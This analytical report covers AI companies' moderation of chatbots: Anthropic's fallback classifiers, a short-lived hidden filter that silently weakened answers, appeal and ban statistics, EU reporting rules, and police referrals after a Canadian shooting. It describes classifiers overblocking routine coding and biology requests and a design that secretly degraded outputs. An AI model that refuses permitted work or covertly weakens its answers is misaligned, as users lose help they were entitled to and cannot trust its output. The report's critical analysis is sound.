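The restriction on frontier AI development affected the least traffic but caused the fiercest dispute, because Anthropic had designed it to be invisible. Fable itself would still answer the restricted requests, but Anthropic would weaken the answers without telling the user, for example by modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activations. Anthropic said it worried that Claude would speed up rival developers who might not have adequate safeguards. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company also cited national security.

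Goldman quotes several critics. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the case that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research. Lambert complained mainly about the secrecy. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, from his newsletter Interconnects, describes the visible biology and cybersecurity filters as frustrating but within Anthropic's rights.

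About a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said these requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 as well. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes its explanation to developers. Anthropic said that a visible filter takes time to get right because people can probe it, so it has to be robust. A hidden filter can be narrower, which let the company ship quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now considered this the wrong trade-off and told Goldman that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

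The trade-off is real, but secrecy also made the low error rate impossible to check. A programmer who receives a weak answer can't tell whether a filter caused it or the model did badly, so false positives go unreported. The 0.03% figure doesn't help to check the error rate, because it estimates only how much traffic the restriction would affect, not how much of that traffic was really frontier development. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes the visible fallback and no longer gives the percentage.

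### A stricter cybersecurity filter in July

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that Fable would return on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

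The new classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. it-daily's *False Positives* relays developers' reports that asking Fable to find unused lines of code triggered a switch to Opus. C, C++ and Rust programmers seemed to be affected most. Words such as "unsafe", an ordinary keyword in Rust, could apparently be enough to trigger a block.

By Anthropic's own account, these extra false positives prevented little harm. Anthropic tested other models, including weaker ones of its own, and found that they could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for the Amazon researchers. It concluded that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The stricter filter presumably helped get the export controls lifted, which benefited Anthropic and its users but is a separate matter from stopping attacks.

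Anthropic attributes the overblocking to what it calls a safety margin. Requests range from clearly safe to clearly harmful, with ambiguous ones in between. Anthropic wants to block the harmful and ambiguous requests, but any classifier makes mistakes near its boundary, so the company moves the boundary towards the safe end and also blocks a band of requests that are probably harmless. If the classifier errs slightly, or someone finds a minor way past it, the requests that get through will probably come from this band. Anthropic made the band much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

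### The August biology update

People with biology questions waited until August for a narrower filter. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", the written rules for what to block and allow, and described harmless uses in detail. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then retrained the classifier on new data based on the rules and checked that it would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research.

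In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across its products. Anthropic said users would see far fewer fallbacks when asking about symptoms, lab results or coursework, and health professionals would get more help with clinical tasks. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, which by then went to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

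The 85% cut in fallbacks mostly reflects a change of policy, so it doesn't mean that the classifier became 85% more accurate. Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to a classifier that is better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones, but it also changed which questions the filter should block. At launch it deliberately blocked almost all biology, so the filter was working roughly as intended when the giraffe question triggered a fallback. The new rules explicitly allow such questions, so the same fallback would now be an error.

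These figures also don't measure missed misuse. Anthropic says the narrower filter still "generally" triggers on dangerous requests, but doesn't say how many get through. Most students and patients no longer trigger fallbacks, so virologists, toxicologists and drug designers, whose questions Anthropic still means to block, make up a larger share of the people affected.

### Fable 5.1 and access for professionals

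Anthropic next loosened the cybersecurity filter when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, both the rules and the classifier changed. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which defenders usually have. It is still not allowed to look for them in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely than defenders to be working without the source. Anthropic accepts that this rule will also block defenders who need to examine compiled programs.

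In *Claude Fable 5.1*, Kelly quotes Anthropic as saying that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Kelly, whose company sells controls for AI agents, argues that customers shouldn't depend on a filter that a provider can retune at any time. He also repeats a claim of 60% fewer false positives, but this is a different measure because some of the interventions that disappeared were correct under the old rules.

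Anthropic's system card includes a much better test of false positives than a count of fallbacks, because it uses real requests that were judged harmless. The company sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older Claude models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5 had, though still more than Opus 5. The result depends on the language model having classified the sessions correctly, and people who chose older models may ask easier questions than those who want Fable.

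Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on a separate set of harmful requests. This is reassuring about the kinds of attack in the test, but a maximum score can't show whether the looser rules made the filter slightly worse.

Anthropic relies on verification for professionals whose ordinary work looks dangerous. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted researchers access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. A Cyber Verification Program does the same for security work on Opus, and as of September, Anthropic planned to add Mythos 5.1 soon. Verification can reduce false positives without making the filter miss more misuse by other users, because it uses information that isn't in the conversation, such as the user's employer.

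Like OpenAI's vetted access, access to Mythos 5.1 helps only people who qualify. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners, and Kelly adds that these were a set of US organisations at the time.

### Whether a false fallback is cheap

Anthropic defends the broad launch filter by arguing that misuse in biology "could potentially be catastrophic", while a false positive only frustrates a user who still gets an answer from a capable model. The arithmetic strongly supports this argument. If a needless fallback costs a user a dollar's worth of time and a biological attack would cost $100 billion, blocking would break even if one in 100 billion blocked requests would otherwise have led to an attack.

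But nobody can measure a probability that small, and the same calculation would justify blocking all of biology forever. Anthropic evidently doesn't accept that conclusion, since it reopened most everyday biology within two months. Each kind of request needs its own calculation. A school question adds practically nothing to anyone's ability to build a weapon, so blocking it is useful only while the classifier can't reliably tell it apart from questions that would help someone build one.

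A fallback to Opus prevents harm only if Opus's answer would help an attacker less than Fable's. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Anthropic on related grounds: "The alternative to Fable was never Mythos. The alternative is Opus." On this view, a user who gets Opus in 5% of sessions is still better off than one who gets it in all of them. That holds for the weeks in which Anthropic had no better filter ready, but it is a weaker defence of lasting restrictions, because Anthropic could have built a more precise filter over the longer period.

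Benchmarks give some idea of what users lose when requests are blocked. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI scored Fable at 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, and at 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. The difference implies that Opus correctly answered about 38% of the questions in Fable's place. For exam questions, then, users lose a great deal from a block only if no other model answers. Whether one does can depend on the product. Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically by default, but on the API, the interface that developers build on, a blocked request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback.

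The filter seems to lower performance more on longer tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those where the safeguards handed work to Opus. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so the filter may not explain the whole gap. Kelly reports a cleaner comparison from Anthropic. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the difference, even though the test involved no real misuse.

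For some professionals, the loss is greater than these scores show. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own protein designers' work about tenfold. If that is right, a drug designer who gets Opus instead may lose months, and patients may wait longer for a treatment. Clinicians had to wait until August for Fable's help with many routine tasks. A security defender who can't get help may leave a flaw open for an attacker who has other tools, so a false positive can make an attack more likely. Anthropic's argument works well for people with a passing question about biology, but much less well for people who work in the restricted fields.

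Some users are also charged for blocked requests. According to *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026), at launch Anthropic didn't charge for a request that its classifiers stopped before any output. By September it was charging for such requests if the biology, distillation or frontier-development classifiers had stopped them, to discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* justifies this by saying that false-positive rates are lowest in these categories. That may well be true by the company's definition, which doesn't count a vaccine researcher's question about a virus as a false positive because it is within the filter's scope. The researcher still pays for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus.

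## Account bans and appeals: what published error figures show

A mistaken ban takes away a user's whole account, whereas a needless fallback means one answer from a weaker model. Anthropic publishes worldwide totals of bans, appeals and bans overturned on appeal. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists government requests for data and child-safety reports but not these totals, so outsiders can't do the same calculations for ChatGPT.

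### Four half-years of bans

Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months. The table combines this figure with those from earlier editions, starting with the February edition of Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals per ban | Overturns per appeal | Overturns per ban |
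|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–Dec 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| Jan–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–Dec 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| Jan–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

It is tempting to read the 0.37% as the share of bans that were mistakes, or to take the 10.6% instead. Neither is an error rate, because about 96.5% of the banned accounts never produced an appeal. Leaving aside justified bans that Anthropic reversed by mistake, the number of overturns depends on three things:

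overturns = wrongful bans × share of wrongly banned users who appeal × share of their appeals that succeed

Anthropic publishes the number of bans overturned on appeal, but not the share of wrongly banned users who appeal or how often those appeals succeed. If half of wrongly banned users appealed and 80% of them succeeded, 42,000 overturned bans would mean 105,000 wrongful bans, or 0.9% of all bans. If only one in ten appealed and half of them succeeded, there would be 840,000 wrongful bans, or 7.4%.

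People also choose whether to appeal. Someone who ran a scam from a free account can open another one, while someone who lost a paid account they need for work has a strong reason to appeal. That would make wrongful bans more common among appeals than among all bans, so the 10.6% would be too high as an estimate for all bans. But appealing takes little effort, so some people whose bans were justified will also try it, and many casual users with a good case won't bother. Both effects lower the figure, and reviewers who reject valid appeals lower it further.

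### What the ban total mixes together

The totals also combine very different offences. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2025) linked bans only to breaches of the company's Usage Policy, the rules on what people may do with Claude. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of Anthropic's consumer and commercial terms and its Supported Region Policy, which covers where people may use its services. It does not break down the totals by reason.

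The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* describes a crackdown on companies that allegedly got around the regional ban through overseas subsidiaries, cloud services and VPNs. Such a crackdown could add many bans to the 2026 figure without any increase in hacking or weapons work.

Ordinary rule-breaking is also far more common than the misuse in the earlier chatbot example. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) cites the company's estimate, from a securities filing, that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A share of revenue isn't a share of accounts, but if 5% of accounts did break some rule, a classifier that judged accounts with the chatbot example's error rates would have a precision of 98% instead of 0.9%.

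So most bans may well be correct even if most of those in a rare category are wrong. If 100,000 of the 11.4 million bans were for suspected weapons work and 90% of those were mistakes, the mistakes would add only 0.8 percentage points to the overall error rate. A biologist or security tester needs the error rate for bans related to their own kind of work.

### Auditing bans at random

Auditing a random sample of bans would avoid the bias that comes from relying on users who choose to appeal. Anthropic could have reviewers judge 1,000 randomly chosen cases without knowing the original decision or whether the user appealed. If 50 bans were unjustified, the estimated error rate would be about 5%, or between 3.7% and 6.5% allowing for chance. For the first half of 2026, that range would mean between 420,000 and 740,000 wrongful bans. Sampling each type of offence separately would show where the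 mistakes were.

The audit would also help the company interpret the appeals. If only five of the 50 wrongly banned users had appealed, the company would know that the appeals process was missing most of the wrongful bans. But auditors can repeat the first reviewer's error, particularly if they see only the same few messages.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, already publishes something similar for posts. It samples content it has acted on and estimates how much of it actually broke the rules (*Precision*, 2025). The first results were above 90% for Facebook and above 87% for Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). At the end of the first half of 2026, the figures were about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026).

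Meta also described the 2025 mistakes as less than 0.1% of everything people posted. This makes the error rate look much lower because the denominator is hundreds of billions of posts, almost none of which anyone tried to remove. At 0.1%, there would be 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

### Meta's higher threshold

Meta tracks the harmful content that people still see by measuring prevalence, the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* calls prevalence the company's most important metric.

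Prevalence and mistake counts together give some idea of what happens when a company raises its threshold. In January 2025, Meta decided to require more confidence before removing content and added layers of review. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta took down less content afterwards and said its mistakes had fallen by half. By August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* put the reduction in mistakes in the United States at more than 75%.

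According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, so people saw it roughly 30% to 50% more often. Meta attributed this increase partly to more sharing and partly to its own efforts to make fewer mistakes.

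The fall in mistakes doesn't show that Meta's decisions became more accurate. Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reports that the company halved the amount of harmful content it removed automatically. If one removal in ten was wrong both before and after the change, halving removals would also halve the number of mistakes. Meta began publishing precision only after the change, so outsiders can't compare precision before and after.

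Average prevalence can also hide harm to a small group. An outside report described by Ynet found that, in comments aimed at US lawmakers, targeted hate rose from 6,900 comments to more than 30,000 after the policy change, and bullying rose from 15,700 to 39,900. Comments on a few politicians' pages hardly affect a percentage of all views on Facebook. But the comparison is weak evidence that the policy change caused the increases, because American politics also changed in early 2025.

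Later prevalence figures are harder to compare. Meta reported further rises in nudity and violent content in the third quarter of 2025, and said they were largely due to changes in how it trained its reviewers. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help measure prevalence from the next report on, which could change the figures again.

A chatbot company could use the same sampling method but would need to count something other than views. Views are a sensible measure for posts, which do more harm as more people see them, but a private conversation about making a weapon has one reader, and the harm depends on what that person does next.

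### Error reporting under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, apart from most small firms, to publish reports on their moderation. Under Article 15, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, these reports must include indicators of the accuracy and "possible rate of error" of automated systems. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned in *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* that this wording allows poor reporting. The law doesn't specify what data a company should test on or which measure of accuracy it should use.

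*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) fixed part of the problem with compulsory templates, which apply from July 2025. Providers must now report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each moderation system and explain how they calculated them. They must also give a measure of exposure, such as the percentage of views that go to forbidden content, and state how many complaints they upheld or reversed and how long the decisions took. The templates include the false-positive rate only as an example of what providers may describe, and providers still choose their own test data.

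Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined the first reports in the new format from eight large platforms. Four of them show how hard the figures are to interpret:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86% | 0.15% |
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
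| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |

YouTube's recall implies that its systems caught about one in 670 violations. If its three figures come from the same test, about 1.1% of the items were violations, and a system that never removed anything would also have been 98.9% accurate.

TikTok's recall looks far better, but its figures are consistent with each other only if about 96% of the items in its test broke the rules. Such a sample probably consists mostly of content TikTok already suspected, so it is weak evidence of what its systems miss among ordinary videos. Snapchat's figures can't all come from a single test, because its precision and recall would require an accuracy of at least about 89%, which is higher than the accuracy it reports. Snapchat may have averaged several systems or used different data for each figure.

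Facebook's EU figure of 96% is higher than the precision of just over 90% that Meta published for part of the same period. Both may be right, because the EU figure covers automated moderation, while Meta's is worldwide and also includes decisions by human reviewers.

AI companies report under the same law. The written part of OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 has a section on accuracy and the possible rate of error but gives no error rate. OpenAI writes that account terminations typically follow manual review and that experts check the reviewers' work. For the automated moderation of GPTs, the customised chatbots that users can share, it cites a 42% improvement on an internal test in a score that combines precision and recall. This suggests that the classifier improved but does not show how many GPTs OpenAI wrongly removed.

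For 2025, both OpenAI and Anthropic published the required figures in separate data files, with short explanatory documents that contain no error rates. According to OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company counts warnings as suspensions of service, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions, so the total of "suspensions" is not the number of people who lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the law, and the company notes that the templates don't always suit a service like Claude. The EU data can't fill the gaps in Anthropic's worldwide ban figures.

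The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* reports that ChatGPT passed the threshold of 45 million monthly EU users, which gave OpenAI four months from August 2026 to meet the additional duties of very large services. These include reporting every six months and breaking down accuracy by language. Anthropic calculated that its EU user numbers for the six months to October 2025 were well below the threshold.

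Stricter reporting duties haven't guaranteed consistent data from social platforms. Trujillo and colleagues found that X reported taking 20.9 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the EU's public database of individual moderation decisions contained none of them.

### Appeals as a check on moderators

The DSA also lets users challenge a decision twice, first through a free complaint to the platform and then through an independent dispute body. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the official data on very large services for the second half of 2025. The services that disclosed outcomes decided 45.3 million complaints and fully or partly reversed their original decisions in 39.1% of them.

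This rate is almost four times Anthropic's latest rate of 10.6%, but that doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. Reversal rates varied from 9.6% at YouTube to 93.5% at the online retailer SHEIN, and a low rate can mean either that the original decisions were good or that reviewers seldom change them. The rate also depends on the quality of the complaints. YouTube imposed about 1.5 million suspensions for clearly unfounded complaints, so many of the complaints it received probably had no merit.

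Independent bodies ruled against the platforms much more often, in 85.5% of the 7,770 disputes they decided. But users submitted only about one out-of-court dispute for every 3,000 complaints that platforms decided internally, and those who persisted may have had the strongest cases.

One of these bodies is the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, which began work in November 2024. Courthouse News reports that by August 2025 it had received nearly 10,000 complaints, found more than 3,300 within its scope and issued over 1,500 rulings. More than three-quarters favoured users, according to RTÉ's *Nudity, bullying and hate speech among complaints to social media appeals body*. Courthouse News adds that platforms often stonewalled the centre when it asked them to correct decisions. If a platform won't hand over the disputed material, a ruling for the user is poor evidence that the platform's original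 decision was wrong.

Demand has since grown, and RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body* reports 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, with account suspensions among the most common subjects. When the centre published its first report, it covered six social platforms and no chatbots.

Appeals are more useful for spotting possible errors than for measuring how many there are. X's *DSA Transparency Report* says that the company's engineers re-examine an automated rule when the rate of complaints or overturns changes sharply. Davy gives an example from Meta in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in one quarter, to 66.6 million. The number of appeals stayed level, but the number of successful ones more than doubled. Davy takes this as a sign that Meta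 had wrongly removed at least some additional content, but warns that appeals can't reveal how much.

Anthropic's figures for early 2026 deserve the same suspicion. The company overturned about 42,000 bans on appeal, but would have overturned only about 13,000 if appeals had succeeded at the previous rate of 3.3%. Perhaps it banned thousands of people under a faulty rule and later restored their accounts together. Reviewers may also have become more lenient, or the company may have extended its bans to offences that are easier to misjudge. Its Transparency Hub doesn't explain the change.

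### Fast bans and formulaic replies

Companies have good reasons to act before they are certain, because an account that sends out scams or looks for ways into other people's computers can do a lot of damage before a reviewer sees it. OpenAI says in its 2024 report that it automates warnings and some penalties to act promptly and consistently against repeat offenders among a very large number of users. A company that acts this quickly depends more on appeals to correct its mistakes.

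Some users doubt that anyone reads their appeals. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a cybersecurity recruiter called tanwe describes losing an account after pasting in candidates' CVs, which contained phrases such as "exploit development". OpenAI rejected the appeal with wording that tanwe had seen other users quote from unrelated cases. Nobody has confirmed the story, and a standard reply doesn't prove that no human read the appeal. OpenAI's 2024 report says that a human agent reviews such appeals. But users can't tell a careful rejection from an automatic one, and the flagged text doesn't include the details that would clear a recruiter, such as the job advertisements.

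A ban is hard to appeal when no reason is given. In a post on the forum Hacker News, *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, someone from an agricultural organisation complains that Anthropic banned their whole team and didn't reply to the team's messages. The writer wonders whether questions about fertiliser or GPS satellites triggered the ban. The account is unverified, but if it is accurate, one decision affected many people, none of whom knew what evidence to send.

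Telling banned users the broad category and the conversation involved would let an innocent user explain what they were doing. It would also give away much less than naming the exact phrase that triggered the ban, which would help attackers avoid that phrase. In less urgent cases, a company could suspend the account temporarily and make the ban permanent only after a person has read the user's explanation. OpenAI follows that order when its classifiers suspect that an upload is child abuse material, removing it temporarily until a human moderator has checked it.

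## Threats of violence and reports to the police

Banning an account doesn't stop its user from committing violence. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, shot dead her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier, after conversations about gun violence, but had not told the police.

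### The decision in June 2025

In a letter to a Canadian minister 16 days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company had handled the case (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had flagged the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then had to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her to the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

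The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) revealed that staff disagreed about the case. According to The Decoder's summary of the Journal's reporting, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, the user had described gun violence over several days, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it. Fortune (2026) instead attributes the decision to those employees.

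Whether OpenAI's leaders overruled employees is now at issue in lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Families filed seven lawsuits in April and survivors later added 30, according to a news report reproduced by the law firm Edelson. By November there were 41, including claims by the province and the school district. McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* that, according to the plaintiffs, two employees who reviewed the account thought the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI's leaders refused such advice, Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*. No court has tested either allegation.

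OpenAI refused to give British Columbia the conversations and asked the court to keep them sealed. It also went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)). In early December, a California judge ordered the conversations made public (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). Without the conversations, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ignored an obvious threat or made a defensible decision about an ambiguous one.

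OpenAI has since loosened its standard for contacting the police. In 2025 it said it might do so if reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. O'Leary wrote that the company now looks for a risk of imminent violence even when the user hasn't mentioned a target, means or time, and that mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under these criteria, she said, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

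She dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have started loosening its criteria before the shooting. She didn't say whether anyone had reviewed the accounts banned under the old criteria. A company that lowers its threshold can also apply the new one to old cases if it has kept the conversations.

### A threshold decision and a detection failure

In June 2025, the classifier correctly flagged a dangerous person, and trained staff read what she had written. A more sensitive classifier would have made no difference, because OpenAI failed at the last step, when it decided how much evidence justified calling the police.

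Recall for the whole process depends on the human reviewers as well as the classifier. If a classifier flags 95% of users who are planning an attack, and reviewers refer one in ten of those to the police, the police hear about only 9.5%. A company that published only the classifier's recall would badly mislead readers about how many of these users are reported.

By contrast, OpenAI failed to detect the attacker's second account until after her name became public, even though it had a system for recognising banned users who return. It then gave the account to the police. O'Leary didn't say whether any classifier had flagged conversations on it. She promised that OpenAI would improve its detection of returning users and periodically check the thresholds its automated systems use for violence.

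Lowering the referral threshold would send the police to more users, most of whom may be harmless. Better detection of returning users would mainly affect people who have already lost an account, although it may require the company to collect more identifying details from everyone.

It is also uncertain how much a referral would have achieved. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy." That is possible, but the police would have had to find a reason to act on conversations from eight months before the attack. OpenAI, arguing that the cases belong in a Canadian court, said they involve local policing, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. Any of these might or might not have stopped the attacker after a call.

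### Over 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI disclosed on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 law enforcement referrals between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company didn't say how many users or conversations the referrals came from, which countries received them, how many concerned threats to specific people, or how many led to arrests or charges. OpenAI also gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so outsiders can't tell how much the looser criteria have increased referrals.

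Among the 800 million weekly users of late 2025, 200 referrals would be one for every four million users. That ratio doesn't measure accuracy. If the police found a real danger in 180 of the 200 cases, the precision of the referrals would be 90%, and if they found a real danger in only 20 of them, it would be 10%. OpenAI's published total would be the same in both scenarios. The total also doesn't include emergency requests from governments, of which OpenAI counted 28 in the first half of 2026.

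More data may follow. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report, which Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, notes is due in 2027. The first edition will cover July to December 2026, with updates every six months. Rijo points out that OpenAI hasn't committed to publishing any particular statistic, only "relevant data" and anonymised examples. To let outsiders judge precision and recall, the company would need to publish:

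- the number of accounts it screened, flagged for violence, sent to human reviewers, escalated and referred
- the number of referrals by country and by type of threat
- what the police found, including cases where they found no danger or couldn't identify the user
- the time between the flagged message and the referral
- the results of a second review of randomly chosen cases that staff decided not to refer
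- known attacks by users, whether or not the system had flagged them

Data & Society's *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* recommends that states require similar figures for users in crisis, including false positives, false negatives and how long it takes to hand a user over to a person.

Even complete data would leave some doubt about precision. When the police visit someone after a referral and no attack follows, they may have prevented one, or the person may never have intended one. The closest practical measure is how often investigators find evidence outside the chat, such as a weapon, a victim who has already received threats, or a written plan. Missed cases are easier to identify afterwards, because an attack by someone reviewers chose not to refer clearly counts as one.

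### Four people whom companies reported

The case with the most outside evidence is that of a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida, described in Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Palm Beach Post. His girlfriend ended the relationship in March 2026 and tried to block him, but he kept contacting her from temporary phone numbers. Over two months he told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. He described waiting outside her gym with flowers and a gun, and shooting her and then himself if she refused to take him back.

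OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff about six days before his arrest on 29 May. Detectives found that the chats matched texts he had sent to his former girlfriend, who described him to investigators as jealous and controlling. He pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking and making written threats, and received eight years' probation. His lawyer said that he had no criminal record and didn't have a gun. The plea establishes that he stalked and threatened her but not whether he would have killed her, and the police had good reason to step in either way.

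The evidence is much thinner in the case of a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. He is accused of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody and went home on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

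Rijo, relying on a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, mentions no evidence from outside the conversations. The farmer's lawyer denies that he is guilty and says that OpenAI handed over only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked replies that might show that he and ChatGPT were writing fiction, or that ChatGPT had encouraged him, or that might make his words look worse. OpenAI nevertheless links to this case to support its claim that referrals help to disrupt "violent plots".

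Anthropic also reports users. On 26 September 2026, a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude that she intended to "shoot up" the sheriff's office. Early the next morning she wrote about a new gun and a "last chance". According to the arrest report described in Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), Anthropic's systems flagged the messages, and reviewers read them and alerted the authorities. Deputies arrested her at home, and she faces a felony charge. The sheriff said the woman had told investigators that she used AI like a diary.

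Anthropic hasn't confirmed how it handled her messages. The published account of her threat relies on what she typed and includes nothing like the texts in the Goldman Sachs case. It is also harder to say whether private words to a chatbot amount to a criminal threat than whether texts to a frightened former partner do. Still, reviewers have little reason to wait when someone names a target and mentions a new gun.

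In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) compares her case with an earlier one in San Francisco. On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user claimed to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. The company banned him and called the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He told a local news site that he had been joking, and as of 4 September the police hadn't arrested him. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company's process had worked as intended.

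More than three days is a long time to wait if the danger is imminent, though perhaps nobody read the message until after the weekend. Brinsa accepts that Anthropic had reason to report both users. He objects that its policies set out what it may do but not who decides, how quickly, or by what standard. The lack of a published standard is more awkward in the San Francisco case, because the company was judging a threat against its own staff.

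These cases can't show how well referrals work in general. People hear about a referral when the police make an arrest and about a missed one when somebody dies. They seldom hear about a visit in which officers found nothing, or about someone who wrote equally alarming things, received no visit and never hurt anyone. Companies can also choose which successes to publicise, while plaintiffs' lawyers look for failures. Readers of the Tumbler Ridge conversations also have the benefit of hindsight, because they know what the writer did next and the reviewers in June 2025 did not.

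### Why words are a poor guide to violence

Threat assessors, who investigate people thought likely to become violent, distinguish making a threat from posing one. Many people who say they want to kill someone never try, and some attackers never make a threat. For their Safe School Initiative (2002), the US Secret Service and Department of Education examined 37 school attacks. Before most of the attacks, other people knew that the attacker was considering or planning violence, but most attackers hadn't threatened their targets directly.

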